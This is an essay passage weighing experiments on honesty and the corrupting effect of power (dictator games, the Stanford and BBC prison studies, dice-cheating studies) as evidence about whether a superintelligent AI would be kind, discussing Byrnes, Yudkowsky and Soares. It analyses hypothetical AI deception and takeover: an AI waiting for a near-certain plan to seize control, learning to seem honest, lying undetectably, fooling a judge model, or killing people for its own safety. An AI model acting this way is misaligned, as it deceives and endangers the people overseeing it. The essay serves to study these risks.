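Most people in these experiments neither behaved perfectly nor took everything they could. Many gave up real gains to stay honest when nobody could catch them, but many also used an excuse when they found one, such as a button they didn't have to press or a partner who could share the blame.

The stakes were small, usually a few dollars and at most about a hundred. A larger sum on paper doesn't always help. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner had 701 readers of a German newspaper decide how to divide €1,000 or €3,000, but paid only one pair. Each reader had about one chance in 700 that his decision would count, so even the €3,000 was worth only about €4 to him on average. (Some still schemed. When the recipient could not learn which sum the dictator had, 7.6% gave exactly €500 out of €3,000, which would pass for half of the smaller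 sum. When the recipient would find out, 2.6% did.)

People might be more honest when a lie would ruin someone than when it would cost a stranger a few dollars, but they might be less honest if they stood to gain a fortune. The wallet and dice experiments can't show which effect would be stronger if the prize were control of the world.

### Is honesty only a fear of being caught?

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Steven Byrnes imagines a pessimist on one shoulder and an optimist on the other, arguing about whether good behaviour depends on a slim chance of getting caught.

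They disagree about the effects of Approval Reward, the pleasure of being well thought of. Byrnes's explanation of how it produces character starts with a man whose friends admire people who know about wine. He talks about wine, sees that his friends are impressed, and enjoys impressing them. Later he enjoys imagining how impressed they would be, even when he is alone, and eventually he takes pride in being a wine connoisseur. Byrnes thinks people come to take pride in honesty or loyalty in a similar way.

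The pessimist thinks this pride still depends on other people. Byrnes considers himself unusually scrupulous about honesty, but when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. This helps deter him because getting caught is always conceivable. A superintelligence could invent lies that nobody could conceivably detect, and then nothing would stop it from lying. If it wanted admiration, it could get more by altering people's brains than by deserving it. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward can make people of similar power cooperate, because they can catch and shame one another, but can't make a superintelligence kind to humans.

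The optimist replies that people also care about the approval of observers who can't do anything to them. A person may want to live up to a character in a cartoon, without any plan to brainwash the character into liking him. The optimist also considers Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he will happily contradict people in public when he is confident that he is right, knowing that they will think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, he would dread contradicting people more than being caught in such a lie. He seems to be protecting his idea of himself as honest and correct.

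One unusually scrupulous man's introspection is weak evidence, but the lost wallet results support the optimist. People were more likely to return wallets that contained money, and cameras made no difference. Kajackaite and Gneezy's results support the pessimist, since some people who seemed unwilling to lie even for $50 were apparently just afraid of looking like liars.

The pessimist also argues that pride may need to be checked against reality occasionally. People who live in isolation or hold unchecked power sometimes go badly wrong, perhaps because nobody corrects them. The optimist suggests finding whatever makes this correction necessary and adjusting it in the AI, but Byrnes sees a dilemma. If an AI keeps learning what is good from some signal, such as people's approval, new technology will eventually create situations where the signal rewards the wrong things. If it stops learning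 from the signal, its understanding of the world will keep changing until what it learned no longer means the same thing. Byrnes has no solution, though he points out that humanity faces the same dilemma about its own future.

Both sides would agree that fear of getting caught isn't enough on its own, because a ruthless AI would wait until it had a plan that was almost sure to work. One commenter argued that a sufficiently risk-averse AI would still cooperate, because it would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes objected that such an AI might also prefer to give pleasing advice and collect its payment today, even if the advice would lead to disaster later. The proposal also works only if rebellion stays risky, which it might not for a powerful enough AI.

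Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power but don't arise automatically. He thinks it matters how the pride begins. If an AI learns what to be proud of from a particular person's approval, it will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest is what reliably earns the approval. The dictators who chose not to click the button had similarly learned to avoid looking unfair, even to themselves, which didn't help the recipient.

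Byrnes has more hope for pride that grows out of something the learner already enjoys. A person who loves wine for its taste will tend to admire others who love it, and so take pride in being like them. He thinks his own honesty grew this way, from a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. An AI that felt the same about confusion might come to take pride in telling people the truth, even when they would rather hear something else. He admits he is still hazy about part of the mechanism. His pessimist finds it terrifying that anyone would rely on something so convoluted in a machine with more power over people than anyone has ever had.

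## Does power corrupt people, or do corrupt people seek power?

The diplomats in New York could ignore parking rules, but they had no authority over New Yorkers. Rulers, managers and prison guards have authority over others. The historian Lord Acton, who wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely," thought such authority was dangerous in itself.

Powerful people could behave badly for three reasons. Power may change them, so that they stop caring about others. Callous people may be more likely to seek power and to get it. Or power may only let people do more of what they already wanted. Evidence that power changes people would help critics of the human existence proof most, because it would mean that real caring can be lost. If callous people are more likely to gain power, the conduct of tyrants doesn't show what a kind person would do with it. And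 if power only lets people act on what they already wanted, we can't tell how much they care by watching them while they are restrained.

### Giving people power at random

Historians can't easily tell whether power corrupts people or corrupt people seek power, because rulers aren't chosen at random. Experimenters can choose leaders that way, so that leaders and followers start out alike on average.

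In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students each supervise workers in a simulated company. Half the students could raise or cut pay, transfer workers or fire them, while the other half could only persuade. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) summarises the results. Students with these powers relied on persuasion in only 16% of their attempts to influence a worker. They thought less of the workers' abilities and tended to attribute the workers' effort to outside pressures such as pay. Only 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke afterwards, compared with 79% of the students without powers.

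Kipnis's explanation does not depend on the manager having a bad character. A manager who can pay or punish people will do so, and may then conclude that they work only because he makes them. It is hard to respect someone who seems to need constant pushing, so he keeps his distance. But each group had only about 14 students. Roughly five of those with power wanted to have coffee with their workers, compared with eleven of those without it. MacLellan found no published replication in the four decades since, and his own pilot had only seven students, who rarely used threats.

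Most later experiments used priming instead of giving participants power. Participants wrote about a time when they had power over somebody, on the assumption that the memory would put them in a powerful person's frame of mind. In a 2006 experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, 57 participants wrote about a time when they had power over somebody or a time when somebody had power over them, then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. A third of those who had remembered having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the others.

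Galinsky's experiment is still part of the standard evidence that power makes people ignore other points of view, and *Power corrupts, but control doesn’t* cites it for that claim. But in 2016 a project called Many Labs 3 repeated another test from Galinsky's paper with about 3,000 people and found almost no difference between the groups.

A 2010 paper by Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Galinsky reported that people primed with power condemned cheating more harshly than others did and also cheated more. In one experiment, participants rolled dice in private to win lottery tickets. Honest reports would have averaged about 50, but the powerless group's reports averaged 59 and the powerful group's averaged 70. Stapel later turned out to have invented the data for dozens of papers. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an annotated reading list, warns about him but adds that, according to Lammers,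 the investigating committee cleared this paper. Still, the sample was small and the method has a poor record.

Some priming studies have also made power look good. In Live Science's *Power Doesn't Corrupt, Study Suggests*, the researcher Joe Magee says that students primed to feel powerful relied more on their own opinions and less on other people's. If this holds up, it could make a powerful person better or worse. The policemen at Józefów, for example, would have done less harm if they had cared less about what their comrades thought.

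Researchers writing on a London School of Economics blog describe a field experiment in which they followed 108 managers for ten workdays and used an exercise to make them feel powerful on half of those days. The managers reported treating colleagues more abusively on the days when they felt powerful, and agreeable managers changed less. Because the experiment compared the same managers on different days, selection can't explain the difference. However, the managers rated their own behaviour, and they already had power on all ten days.

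### Real power and real money

Participants who have just written about being in charge don't actually have power during the experiment, and they may guess how the experimenter expects them to behave. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided both problems with a version of the dictator game. They randomly appointed 162 Swiss students as leaders, who decided how much they and their followers earned. The followers were in the same room but didn't know who their leader was.

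By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to make the follower 20 better off, or gain 50 by making the follower 60 worse off. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and left the followers 180 worse off. Both selfish options reduced the group's total points.

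| Followers | Options | Estimated chance of a selfish choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues concluded that power corrupts. They express the idea as a formula for how satisfied a leader is with a decision:

satisfaction = L + l·x − θ(p) × max(x − n, 0)

*L* is what the leader starts with, *x* is how far he goes in helping himself, and *l* is what he gains from each step. The norm *n* is the furthest that other people consider acceptable. Each step beyond it adds guilt, θ, which is supposed to shrink as his power *p* grows. If a leader's guilt really does shrink in this way, power changes him.

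The table doesn't establish this, though. Suppose a leader would feel equally guilty about any selfish choice, however much he gained, and that avoiding the guilt is worth 100 points to him. He will turn down a gain of 50 and accept a gain of 150. Adding the fourth option would then lead him to choose selfishly without changing him. Adding followers also made the selfish choice easier to excuse, because the total loss stayed at 60 points and each of three followers lost only 20. Both results are compatible with people keeping the same values while the selfish choice becomes more attractive.

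The second experiment had 168 leaders and ran for 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% named the selfish option. Every leader began with one follower. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders got two more followers, and after another five they could also choose a very selfish option. Their estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. For leaders whose power stayed the same, that chance stayed between 13% and 15%. Most of the increase came when the very selfish option offered leaders a bigger payoff, which again suggests temptation more than a change in their values.

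Among the leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, only 19% of those who gained power avoided it throughout the last ten rounds. Even among those who gained no extra power, only 47% did. Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty behaved better at the start, but there was no sign that their honesty protected them as their power grew. Selfishness increased most among powerful leaders with high testosterone, although an interaction like this needs to be replicated in a larger sample.

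In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used a similar game but also tested how leaders reasoned about moral problems. Leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles when reasoning. Leaders with more options behaved more selfishly, but their moral reasoning did not explain why. This is some of the better evidence that power can affect how people think, and it suggests that temptation and a change in thinking may operate separately. But a change during an hour in a laboratory may not last, and nobody has randomly assigned people to hold power for years.

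### The Stanford prison and the BBC's

The most famous experiment on power is weaker evidence than any of these games. In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist at Stanford University, paid young men $15 a day to live in a mock prison in a basement, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. Guards made prisoners do push-ups and sleep on concrete, and kept them from using the toilet. Zimbardo had planned to run the prison for two weeks but stopped after six days. For decades, textbooks used the experiment to teach that ordinary people become cruel when given power over others.

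The French researcher Thibault Le Texier examined the experiment's archives and published a critique in *American Psychologist* in 2019. He found that Zimbardo had briefed the guards on the atmosphere he wanted, in which prisoners would feel bored, afraid and powerless. The "warden" was an undergraduate who had already tried out a mock prison in a student residence and who supplied many of the rules. In one recording, he urges a gentle guard to be tougher for the sake of the research. One of the cruellest guards later said he had been playing a part he based on a film. Zimbardo replied that nobody had told the guards which cruelties to inflict and they had invented many themselves.

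Zimbardo's reply is fair, but the experiment can't show what power does by itself if the person in charge also tells people to be intimidating. It is closer to Milgram's experiments, in which people did harm for a researcher they trusted. The guards also behaved very differently from one another. By Zimbardo's account, about a third were cruel, while others did the prisoners small favours. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* draws the lesson that power doesn't corrupt everyone equally.

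The volunteers may have been unusual too. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two versions of Zimbardo's newspaper advertisement, one for a study of "prison life" and one without those words. People who answered the prison version scored higher on aggression, narcissism and desire to dominate others, and lower on empathy. Zimbardo's random assignment made the guards and prisoners comparable, but both groups may still have differed from typical students.

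Reicher and Haslam (2005), in *The Psychology of Tyranny*, questioned whether absolute power corrupts absolutely, after running a study with the BBC. In 2001 they put 15 men in a mock prison and didn't tell the guards how to behave. The guards had better food and living quarters but were uneasy about their authority and never agreed on how to use it. The prisoners united against them and broke out on the sixth day. Guards and prisoners then set up a commune, which soon began to fail because some members wouldn't work for it. A few men proposed a new and much harsher regime, with themselves as the guards, and many of the others were losing the will to resist. Reicher and Haslam ended the study early.

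Reicher and Haslam concluded that people use power harshly when they identify with a group that wants them to, and that tyranny becomes attractive when a group can't keep order in any other way. Their study is good evidence that a guard's uniform isn't enough to make someone harsh. But the men knew that television viewers would see them, so they were far more accountable than most real guards, and the study observed only one prison.

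### Who wants power?

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2014), Hanna and Wang tested whether dishonest people are drawn to government work in India. They asked 669 students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them according to the total they reported. An honest student would average 147 points, and only one honest student in a hundred would get more than about 173, but 34% of the students reported more than that. Students who seemed to have cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job.

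The same test predicted misconduct at work. Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance other researchers had checked at random over two years. Nurses with above-average dice totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. But the nurses as a group cheated much less than the students. Only about 9% of them reported totals higher than 99% of honest people would get. So the study doesn't show that government in India is full of the worst cheats. Wang said in The Harvard Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013) that the findings need not apply elsewhere.

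*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2015) found the reverse in Denmark, where dishonest students were less likely to want government jobs. Students of law, economics and political science guessed the outcome of a die roll but reported the guess only after seeing the result, so they could cheat without any risk. Between 17% and 23% cheated practically every time. Those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the rest. Dishonest students cared more about money, and Danish government jobs pay less than private ones. Students' answers about jobs with different salaries showed that higher public pay would attract more of the dishonest ones.

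A job can attract honest or dishonest people, depending on what it offers, and corrupt governments don't always attract the dishonest. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, which compares 1,091 prospective public employees in ten countries, links their dishonesty to national levels of corruption. But in a similar experiment in Russia, where corruption is widespread, students who wanted to become officials cheated less than other students. A reanalysis of the lost-wallet experiment in 40 countries found that public employees were about as likely as private ones to contact the owner.

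A district nurse has little power, however, and competition to lead a country may select people much more harshly. In 2020 Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros used experts' ratings to compare a small group of leaders known as autocrats with well over a hundred other politicians. The autocrats scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). But the experts knew how these men governed, and knowing that a leader jails journalists, for example, makes it hard to rate him as agreeable. The experts also rated the leaders after they had risen to prominence, so the ratings can't show whether the callousness or the power came first.

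Corrupt people may be more likely to gain power, and power may then make them worse. The political scientist Betty Glad argued in 2002 that tyrants such as Stalin, Hitler and Saddam Hussein had grandiose and ruthless personalities that helped them rise. In her account, once they had absolute power, nobody around them dared to contradict their fantasies, and their behaviour became more reckless.

### Does power reveal character?

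Aristotle quotes an old saying that office will show the man. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues tested something like it in 2012. They measured students' moral identity, which is how much being fair, caring and generous matters to a person's sense of who he is. Some of the students wrote about having power and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool to improve his own chance of winning $100, but the pool would run out if everyone took too much.

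Among students who had written about an ordinary day, moral identity made little difference to how many points they took. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points on average, and students with a strong one took about 5.5. The same team found a similar pattern in a survey of working adults. Power seemed to strengthen the tendencies people already had. Serena Chen and colleagues had earlier found something similar. When people who tend to think about others' needs had power to divide chores, they gave themselves more of the work, while people who tend to keep track of what they are owed gave more of it to the other person.

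These results are uncertain, because the student experiment relied on priming, and Bendahan and colleagues, who used real power, found that honesty did not protect leaders from corruption. The two teams could both be right, since they measured different traits, and a person can dislike cheating without thinking much about whether he is generous. If the results held up, they would be encouraging, because someone who cared enough would be safe with power, perhaps even safer than without it.

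King Leopold II of Belgium comes close to a controlled comparison, because he had two kinds of power at the same time. He inherited the Belgian throne rather than fighting for it, and ruled under a constitution and an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where his agents forced people to gather rubber, took hostages and mutilated people to terrorise them, and millions died. His character needn't have changed between the two countries, because he could do in the Congo what Belgians would never have let him do to them. The comparison isn't clean, since most Belgians regarded the Congolese as inferior outsiders, and Leopold might have treated Belgians better even if he had held absolute power over them.

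### Yudkowsky's sincere rebels

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, proposed an evolutionary explanation in 2008. If a chief in an ancestral tribe used his position to take several wives and give his children more of the meat, he would leave more descendants than a chief who didn't, and many of them would inherit that tendency. But he had to become chief first, and nobody would support a man who promised to take more than his share. Lying about his plans was risky because people are imperfect liars.

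A young man who honestly believed that the chief was corrupt had nothing to hide, so evolution favoured men who were idealists while they were weak and enjoyed power once they had it. The young rebel had no secret plan, and evolution never gave him a conscious wish for descendants. After he won, he began to feel that he deserved more because of all he had done for the tribe. Then another young man noticed how corrupt he had become.

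On this account, power changes people's conduct by waking something that was already in them. Yudkowsky warned his readers not to think of corrupt rulers as "evil mutants" with a defect that they themselves lacked. He had once written a reply to a journalist's hostile article about him, and realised that he could make the man look bad and nobody would correct him. The thought gave him a surge of pleasure, which he recognised and waited out. He concluded that people can beat the temptation, but that someone who has beaten it should look for ways to avoid absolute power, not decide that he is now fit to hold it. (He also held that an AI would not have this tendency unless somebody built it in.)

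The theory predicts that people will sincerely condemn selfish leadership and then practise it. The Swiss students did this, but people who underestimate temptation would do the same even without an evolved tendency to be corrupted by power. Yudkowsky himself raised a harder problem for the theory. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be egalitarian, and their men join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them, so there may have been few chiefs for evolution to shape.

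One reader who commented on the post pointed out that Hitler and Stalin hardly indulged themselves in the ways the theory predicts. They had almost total power over millions of people but kept no harems and fathered few children. They used their power to gain more of it and to hurt supposed enemies. The theory fits better with Mao, whose doctor described his many young mistresses, and better still with Moulay Ismail, a sultan of Morocco who reportedly had more than 800 children. But the rulers it explains badly are among those who killed the most people. One could reply that evolution gave men a love of power itself, which once led to wives and meat but can now lead to almost anything. That would save the theory but make it much vaguer.

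Another reader doubted that the revolutionaries had ever been good. Stalin may always have believed that communism justified sending opponents to prison camps, in which case power only let him act on that belief. A third noted that the more ruthless man kept winning, since Stalin disposed of everybody who threatened him. Someone else suggested looking at petty officials, who haven't fought their way up as rulers have. If they also become capricious, ambition can't be the whole explanation, although boredom might fully explain their behavior.

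One reader rejected the idea that power corrupts at all, arguing that people behave as they always have and power changes how much their behaviour matters. In the reader's examples, a builder who does favours for his friends is a good friend, but he would be corrupt if he did the same as a politician. A man who sleeps with anyone he can is merely sad until he holds office, when he becomes an abuser of power.

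This is a good point about how people use the word "corrupt", and it fits many scandals, but it overlooks what changes when the man gains power. The builder gives away his own time, while the politician gives away contracts that belong to the public. The politician's lovers may also be afraid to refuse him. A decent person would notice these differences and stop, so carrying on as before is a failure to care, even if nothing in him has changed. The same would apply to an agent whose small faults did no harm until it became powerful.

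### People who used power well

Defenders of the human existence proof have replied with examples of powerful people who remained kind, most often parents. A newborn can't resist, complain or leave, and most parents get up at night to feed it. In the United States, the authorities confirm abuse or neglect of somewhat less than 1% of children each year. Many more cases go unreported, but that is still a remarkable record for tens of millions of ordinary people with nearly absolute power, few of whom had to pass any test of character.

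Power therefore doesn't always destroy caring. But parents start with an unusually strong attachment to their child, and natural selection would have favoured making it last. Relatives and neighbours are also usually watching, and the imbalance of power shrinks as the child grows up. The example suggests that strong caring can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but it is weaker evidence that the milder goodwill people feel towards strangers would survive one.

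George Washington is the usual example of a ruler who gave up power. He resigned command of a victorious army in 1783, when he might have made himself king, and he left the presidency after two terms. One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that the crown had tempted him much, since ruling a couple of million unruly farmers would have given him little that owning slaves didn't. The remark is flippant, but Washington did keep his power over slaves for as long as he lived, even though he refused it over his fellow citizens. When Ona Judge, a young woman enslaved in his household, escaped in 1796, he used his position as president to try to get her back, and he was still trying three years later. He arranged in his will to free the people he owned, but only after his wife's death.

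Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, is a different kind of counterexample, because he kept power and used it. Singapore grew rich under him, and its government became one of the least corrupt in the world. He also imprisoned opponents without trial, one of them for 23 years, and sued critics. He did not rule to enrich himself, so power doesn't make everyone steal. It is hard to say whether power made him harsher, since he was a tough politician from the start. Throughout, he faced outside checks, because he had to hold elections and a small trading city could not risk frightening away foreign investors.

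One alignment writer goes further and argues that truly secure power would improve most people. Past rulers lived in fear, because losing power could mean torture and death for them and their families, and their advisers flattered them. Without rivals, shortages or flatterers, the writer thinks, an ordinary person with some goodwill towards others would have no reason to be cruel and plenty of time to become wiser. This fits Stalin, who killed many people because he suspected plots, better than Leopold, who lived safely in Brussels and faced no threat from the people of the Congo. The writer blames greed for what happened there and expects greed to fade when a ruler already has everything, but Leopold was one of the richest men in Europe.

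## Do human failings predict anything about a mind built differently?

Our ancestors needed allies and raised children who stayed helpless for years, so natural selection gave them a capacity for love and pity. They also fought their neighbours and competed for rank, and natural selection presumably gave them spite and a taste for domination in much the same way. Pessimists about AI often call human kindness an accident of evolution that a machine has no reason to share, but they then have to explain why the same isn't true of cruelty.

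Optimists also have to treat human evidence consistently. If they cite loving parents as evidence about AI, they can't dismiss the massacre at Józefów as a peculiarity of primates.

### Would power corrupt an AI?

Yudkowsky, a pessimist about AI, thought that corruption by power would not carry over from humans to AI. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), the sequel to his evolutionary account of corruption, describes people as running on "corrupted hardware", so someone shouldn't trust even a sincere belief that their tribe would be better off if they seized power. Yudkowsky recommended a rule that sounds absurd at first: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power, even when that would be good for the tribe.

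The rule corrects a human bias. Yudkowsky also imagined creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using up somebody's oxygen, and would need a rule to be more selfish. A mind with neither bias could do whatever had the best results. Yudkowsky would not push one person in front of a train to save five, but he would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI judged that it should.

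He called corruption by power "a specific biological adaptation" and thought a Friendly AI, meaning one built to benefit humanity, would not develop it spontaneously.

A reader, Phil Goetz, objected that a story about tribal chiefs couldn't establish Yudkowsky's claim, because competition might produce the same behaviour in anything that competes, including AIs. He thought the claim might hold only for a single AI in complete control of the world. Another reader expected self-serving AIs to win out over friendly ones, and a third gave the reason that an unfriendly AI can do anything a friendly one can, but not the reverse.

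One reply was that animals needed inborn urges because they couldn't work out good strategies for themselves, whereas an AI could adopt a strategy when it was useful and drop it afterwards. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would come to enjoy power as a chief does, but an uncorrupted AI might still do great harm. One reader imagined a Friendly AI that believed it was humanity's only protection against unfriendly ones. It might conclude that it should kill a million people to keep itself safe.

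### Malice and indifference

Pessimists usually answer the symmetry challenge by arguing that a mind will be indifferent to others' suffering unless something in it makes that suffering matter. Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that wants only paperclips. It does not hate people, but they are made of atoms it could use. Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which parts of this argument he rejected, and in his reply Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016).

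This answer accounts for indifference, but it also implies that malice would be rare. An agent that enjoys its enemy's pain and one that pities its enemy both have to notice the pain and attach a value to it. In Byrnes's model of human social drives, they differ only in whether that value is positive or negative. So a pessimist who gives this answer can't also treat sadistic guards as evidence about AI. And since a paperclip-maker would have no comrades, the pessimist can't use the policemen who shot villagers to spare their comrades a horrible job either.

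In 2022, Nate Soares, who ran the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argued in more detail that niceness is unnatural. He was answering people, including advocates of shard theory, who hoped that an AI might become kind if developers trained it among other agents and rewarded it for treating them well. He gave four reasons to doubt this.

First, kindness probably spread because it made our ancestors more trustworthy allies, but other traits could do that too. An AI might earn trust through a record of honesty or by letting others inspect its mind. Two AIs might even merge into one instead of forming an alliance.

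Soares also argued that human kindness has many settings, such as how long our patience lasts, which kinds of cheating make us angry and how far we adopt a friend's goals as our own. A mind with different settings for all of these might not be one we would call kind.

Soares's third reason is that human empathy may come from people understanding others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, which would explain why picturing someone's pain hurts. An AI with separate machinery for the two might fully understand our pain and feel nothing. He compared people who expect all minds to work like ours to someone who knows only animals and assumes that, because horses taste good when cooked, every other powerful vehicle will too.

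Finally, an AI that thought about its goals might remove its own kindness. Suppose it noticed that it was kind only to people in front of its camera. A person who noticed a similar inconsistency might decide to care about distant people too, but the AI might resolve its own by caring about nobody.

A reader who had reviewed most of the shard theory essays accepted that kindness won't appear by default, but thought developers could still build it. Developers don't need to repeat evolution, because researchers can study its results in human brains. If empathy requires the same machinery for oneself and others, developers would have to design AI that way. The reader even expected AI systems to develop such machinery, since it is an efficient shortcut and machine learning tends to find shortcuts.

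The reader also thought that an agent that valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would avoid changes it foresaw would destroy that value. Human experience gives this some support, since people who love their children don't usually want a pill that would make them stop. But the reader conceded that it would be hard to preserve the value until the agent came to approve of it. Turner had listed much the same difficulty among the open problems in his plan for training an AI to value diamonds.

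Soares's points about settings and machinery are good reasons to distrust any forecast of AI kindness or cruelty that relies on human psychology. He seems to accept this, since he suggested that power might corrupt an AI slightly differently from people, with a trigger that nobody had thought to guard against. His point about reflection is weaker, because reflection can also improve an agent. He himself described a person who enjoys sneering at outsiders but eventually stops because of a faint doubt about it.

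### Byrnes's argument that AI will be ruthless

Indifference does no harm by itself. Byrnes makes this point in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) when he agrees that almost nothing in the world is a ruthless sociopath, since most things, like clods of earth, have no intelligence at all. He therefore needs to explain why a highly capable AI would be both indifferent to people and ready to act at their expense.

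1. An AI that can run an innovative company for years, or found a new science, isn't choosing its actions at random. Something must be finding the actions that work.
2. Only two known methods can do this well enough. One is to search for actions that bring about a desired result, as reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do. The other is to imitate people.
3. A search uses whatever means score well, so it will disregard people's welfare unless somebody writes that welfare into the objective in a way that works.
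4. An AI that imitates people is not ruthless by default, because most people are not.
5. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know, and a superintelligence would have to go far beyond it.
6. A superintelligence will therefore get its abilities from search. Either developers will replace language models with something else, or they will modify them until search dominates.
7. So it will be ruthless, unless somebody first discovers how to write an objective that prevents this.

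A lot of experience supports the third step. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, a later essay, Byrnes retells the story of a student who evolved programs to play a kind of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program learned to win by default by making its move so far away that the opposing program crashed. Byrnes expects similar surprises when the objective concerns people. An AI that searches for ways to keep someone happy may find that drugs work best, and one that loses points for lying may learn to lie without getting caught.

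A commenter pointed out that some ruthless programs are harmless. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had no concern for people, but it wouldn't have blackmailed its opponent because it had no information about anything except chess. Byrnes agreed, but replied that an AI would need information about people to run a company. He also said that a ruthless AI need not be a perfect optimiser or have only one goal. An AI that made mistakes, or had the goal of making staples as well as paperclips, would still lack concern for people.

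Humans look like a counterexample to the third step. Byrnes thinks human brains choose actions entirely by reinforcement and planning, and do not imitate the way a language model does. A model that can predict the next word can output it directly, but a child who hears a word still has to learn how to move her mouth to say it. Yet most people aren't ruthless, which he attributes to unusual features of the human reward system, such as Approval Reward.

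Byrnes accepts a version of the human existence proof. He takes human kindness as a strong hint that search and kindness can coexist, but he says only that a solution "probably exists". For all he knows, a reward system like ours may produce a kind person only if the learner has a human body and grows up among people at human speed.

### Could imitation carry kindness further?

Many of the objections in the comments were about the second and fifth steps. Victor Levoso argued that people invent things, so a good enough imitator of people would invent things too. It would search for plans as people do, but it would also have the social motives that restrain people. (Levoso thought that developers who tried this would probably still make a ruthless AI by accident. His complaint was that Byrnes hadn't answered the best version of the optimists' case.)

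Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of AIs spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box, with no new information from outside. Humanity was once in that position, and it invented mathematics and industry from nothing. Byrnes thinks language models could not do the same. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But it has not learned how Joe got from one state to the other, at least not well enough to make the same kind of progress in a subject nobody has invented yet.

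To build whole new fields, the AIs would have to keep retraining themselves on their own discoveries, and they would need a test to decide which discoveries to keep. Byrnes thinks any test good enough for this would amount to an objective. After enough centuries in the box, nearly everything in the AIs would come from that objective rather than from the human text they started with.

Language models have since made discoveries in mathematics, such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Byrnes replies that mathematicians could quickly understand the disproof using ideas they already had, while the AIs in the box would have to develop centuries' worth of new ideas. He is right that the box is a much harder test, but the difference is one of degree, and an AI might become powerful enough to be dangerous well before it could pass.

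Current language models already combine the two methods, because developers follow imitation with reinforcement, including on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes compares how much each contributes. He counts in bits of selection, where one bit is one halving of a pool of candidates:

bits = log₂(chance of success after training / chance of success before)

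In Byrnes's made-up example, imitation raises the chance of solving some problem from about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, which takes 322 bits. Reinforcement then raises it from 0.1% to 90%, which takes only about 10 bits, although it turns a useless system into a useful one. Byrnes thinks these models are mostly not ruthless because imitation supplies most of the bits. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he had already said that imitation makes it easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from them. He expects further reinforcement to make them less nice.

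One reader answered that bits are a poor measure of what matters for safety. A model uses many bits to store facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, but its goals might take up very few. A kind agent and a ruthless one could know almost the same things. The reader could imagine reinforcement producing a ruthless agent with a few leftover human habits, or an eager, human-like agent with ruthless instincts that it disapproved of. Byrnes mostly agreed, and said he didn't know how to work out from first principles how fast the niceness would fade.

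This is the weakest point in his argument. He claims in the sixth step that search will come to dominate, and assumes in the seventh that human motives will be gone by then. An AI that learned by search from the beginning would have no human motives to lose, but one that started by imitating people might keep some of theirs even after search had supplied most of its new abilities.

Another commenter suggested that an AI might keep its values if developers went on training its character for as long as it kept learning, and if it interpreted new experiences in light of the values it already had, as people do. The commenter thought this more likely than not to work, but was less confident about a superintelligence. Byrnes answered that such training depends on patterns in human writing, where people who say they will be honest usually are. If everyone on the internet who said this had then told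 a lie, the same training would produce a liar. He therefore expected the training to work less and less well as the AI moved away from human text. Developers could instead use an unchanging copy of the early model as a judge, but he thought the AI would learn to fool it.

*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* raises a related doubt, that a language model's character is unlikely to last into superintelligence because the training that produces it is so unlike human learning. Neither doubt is conclusive. Byrnes and the commenter were discussing a kind of AI that Byrnes thinks nobody could make from a language model, so they had to rely mostly on intuition.

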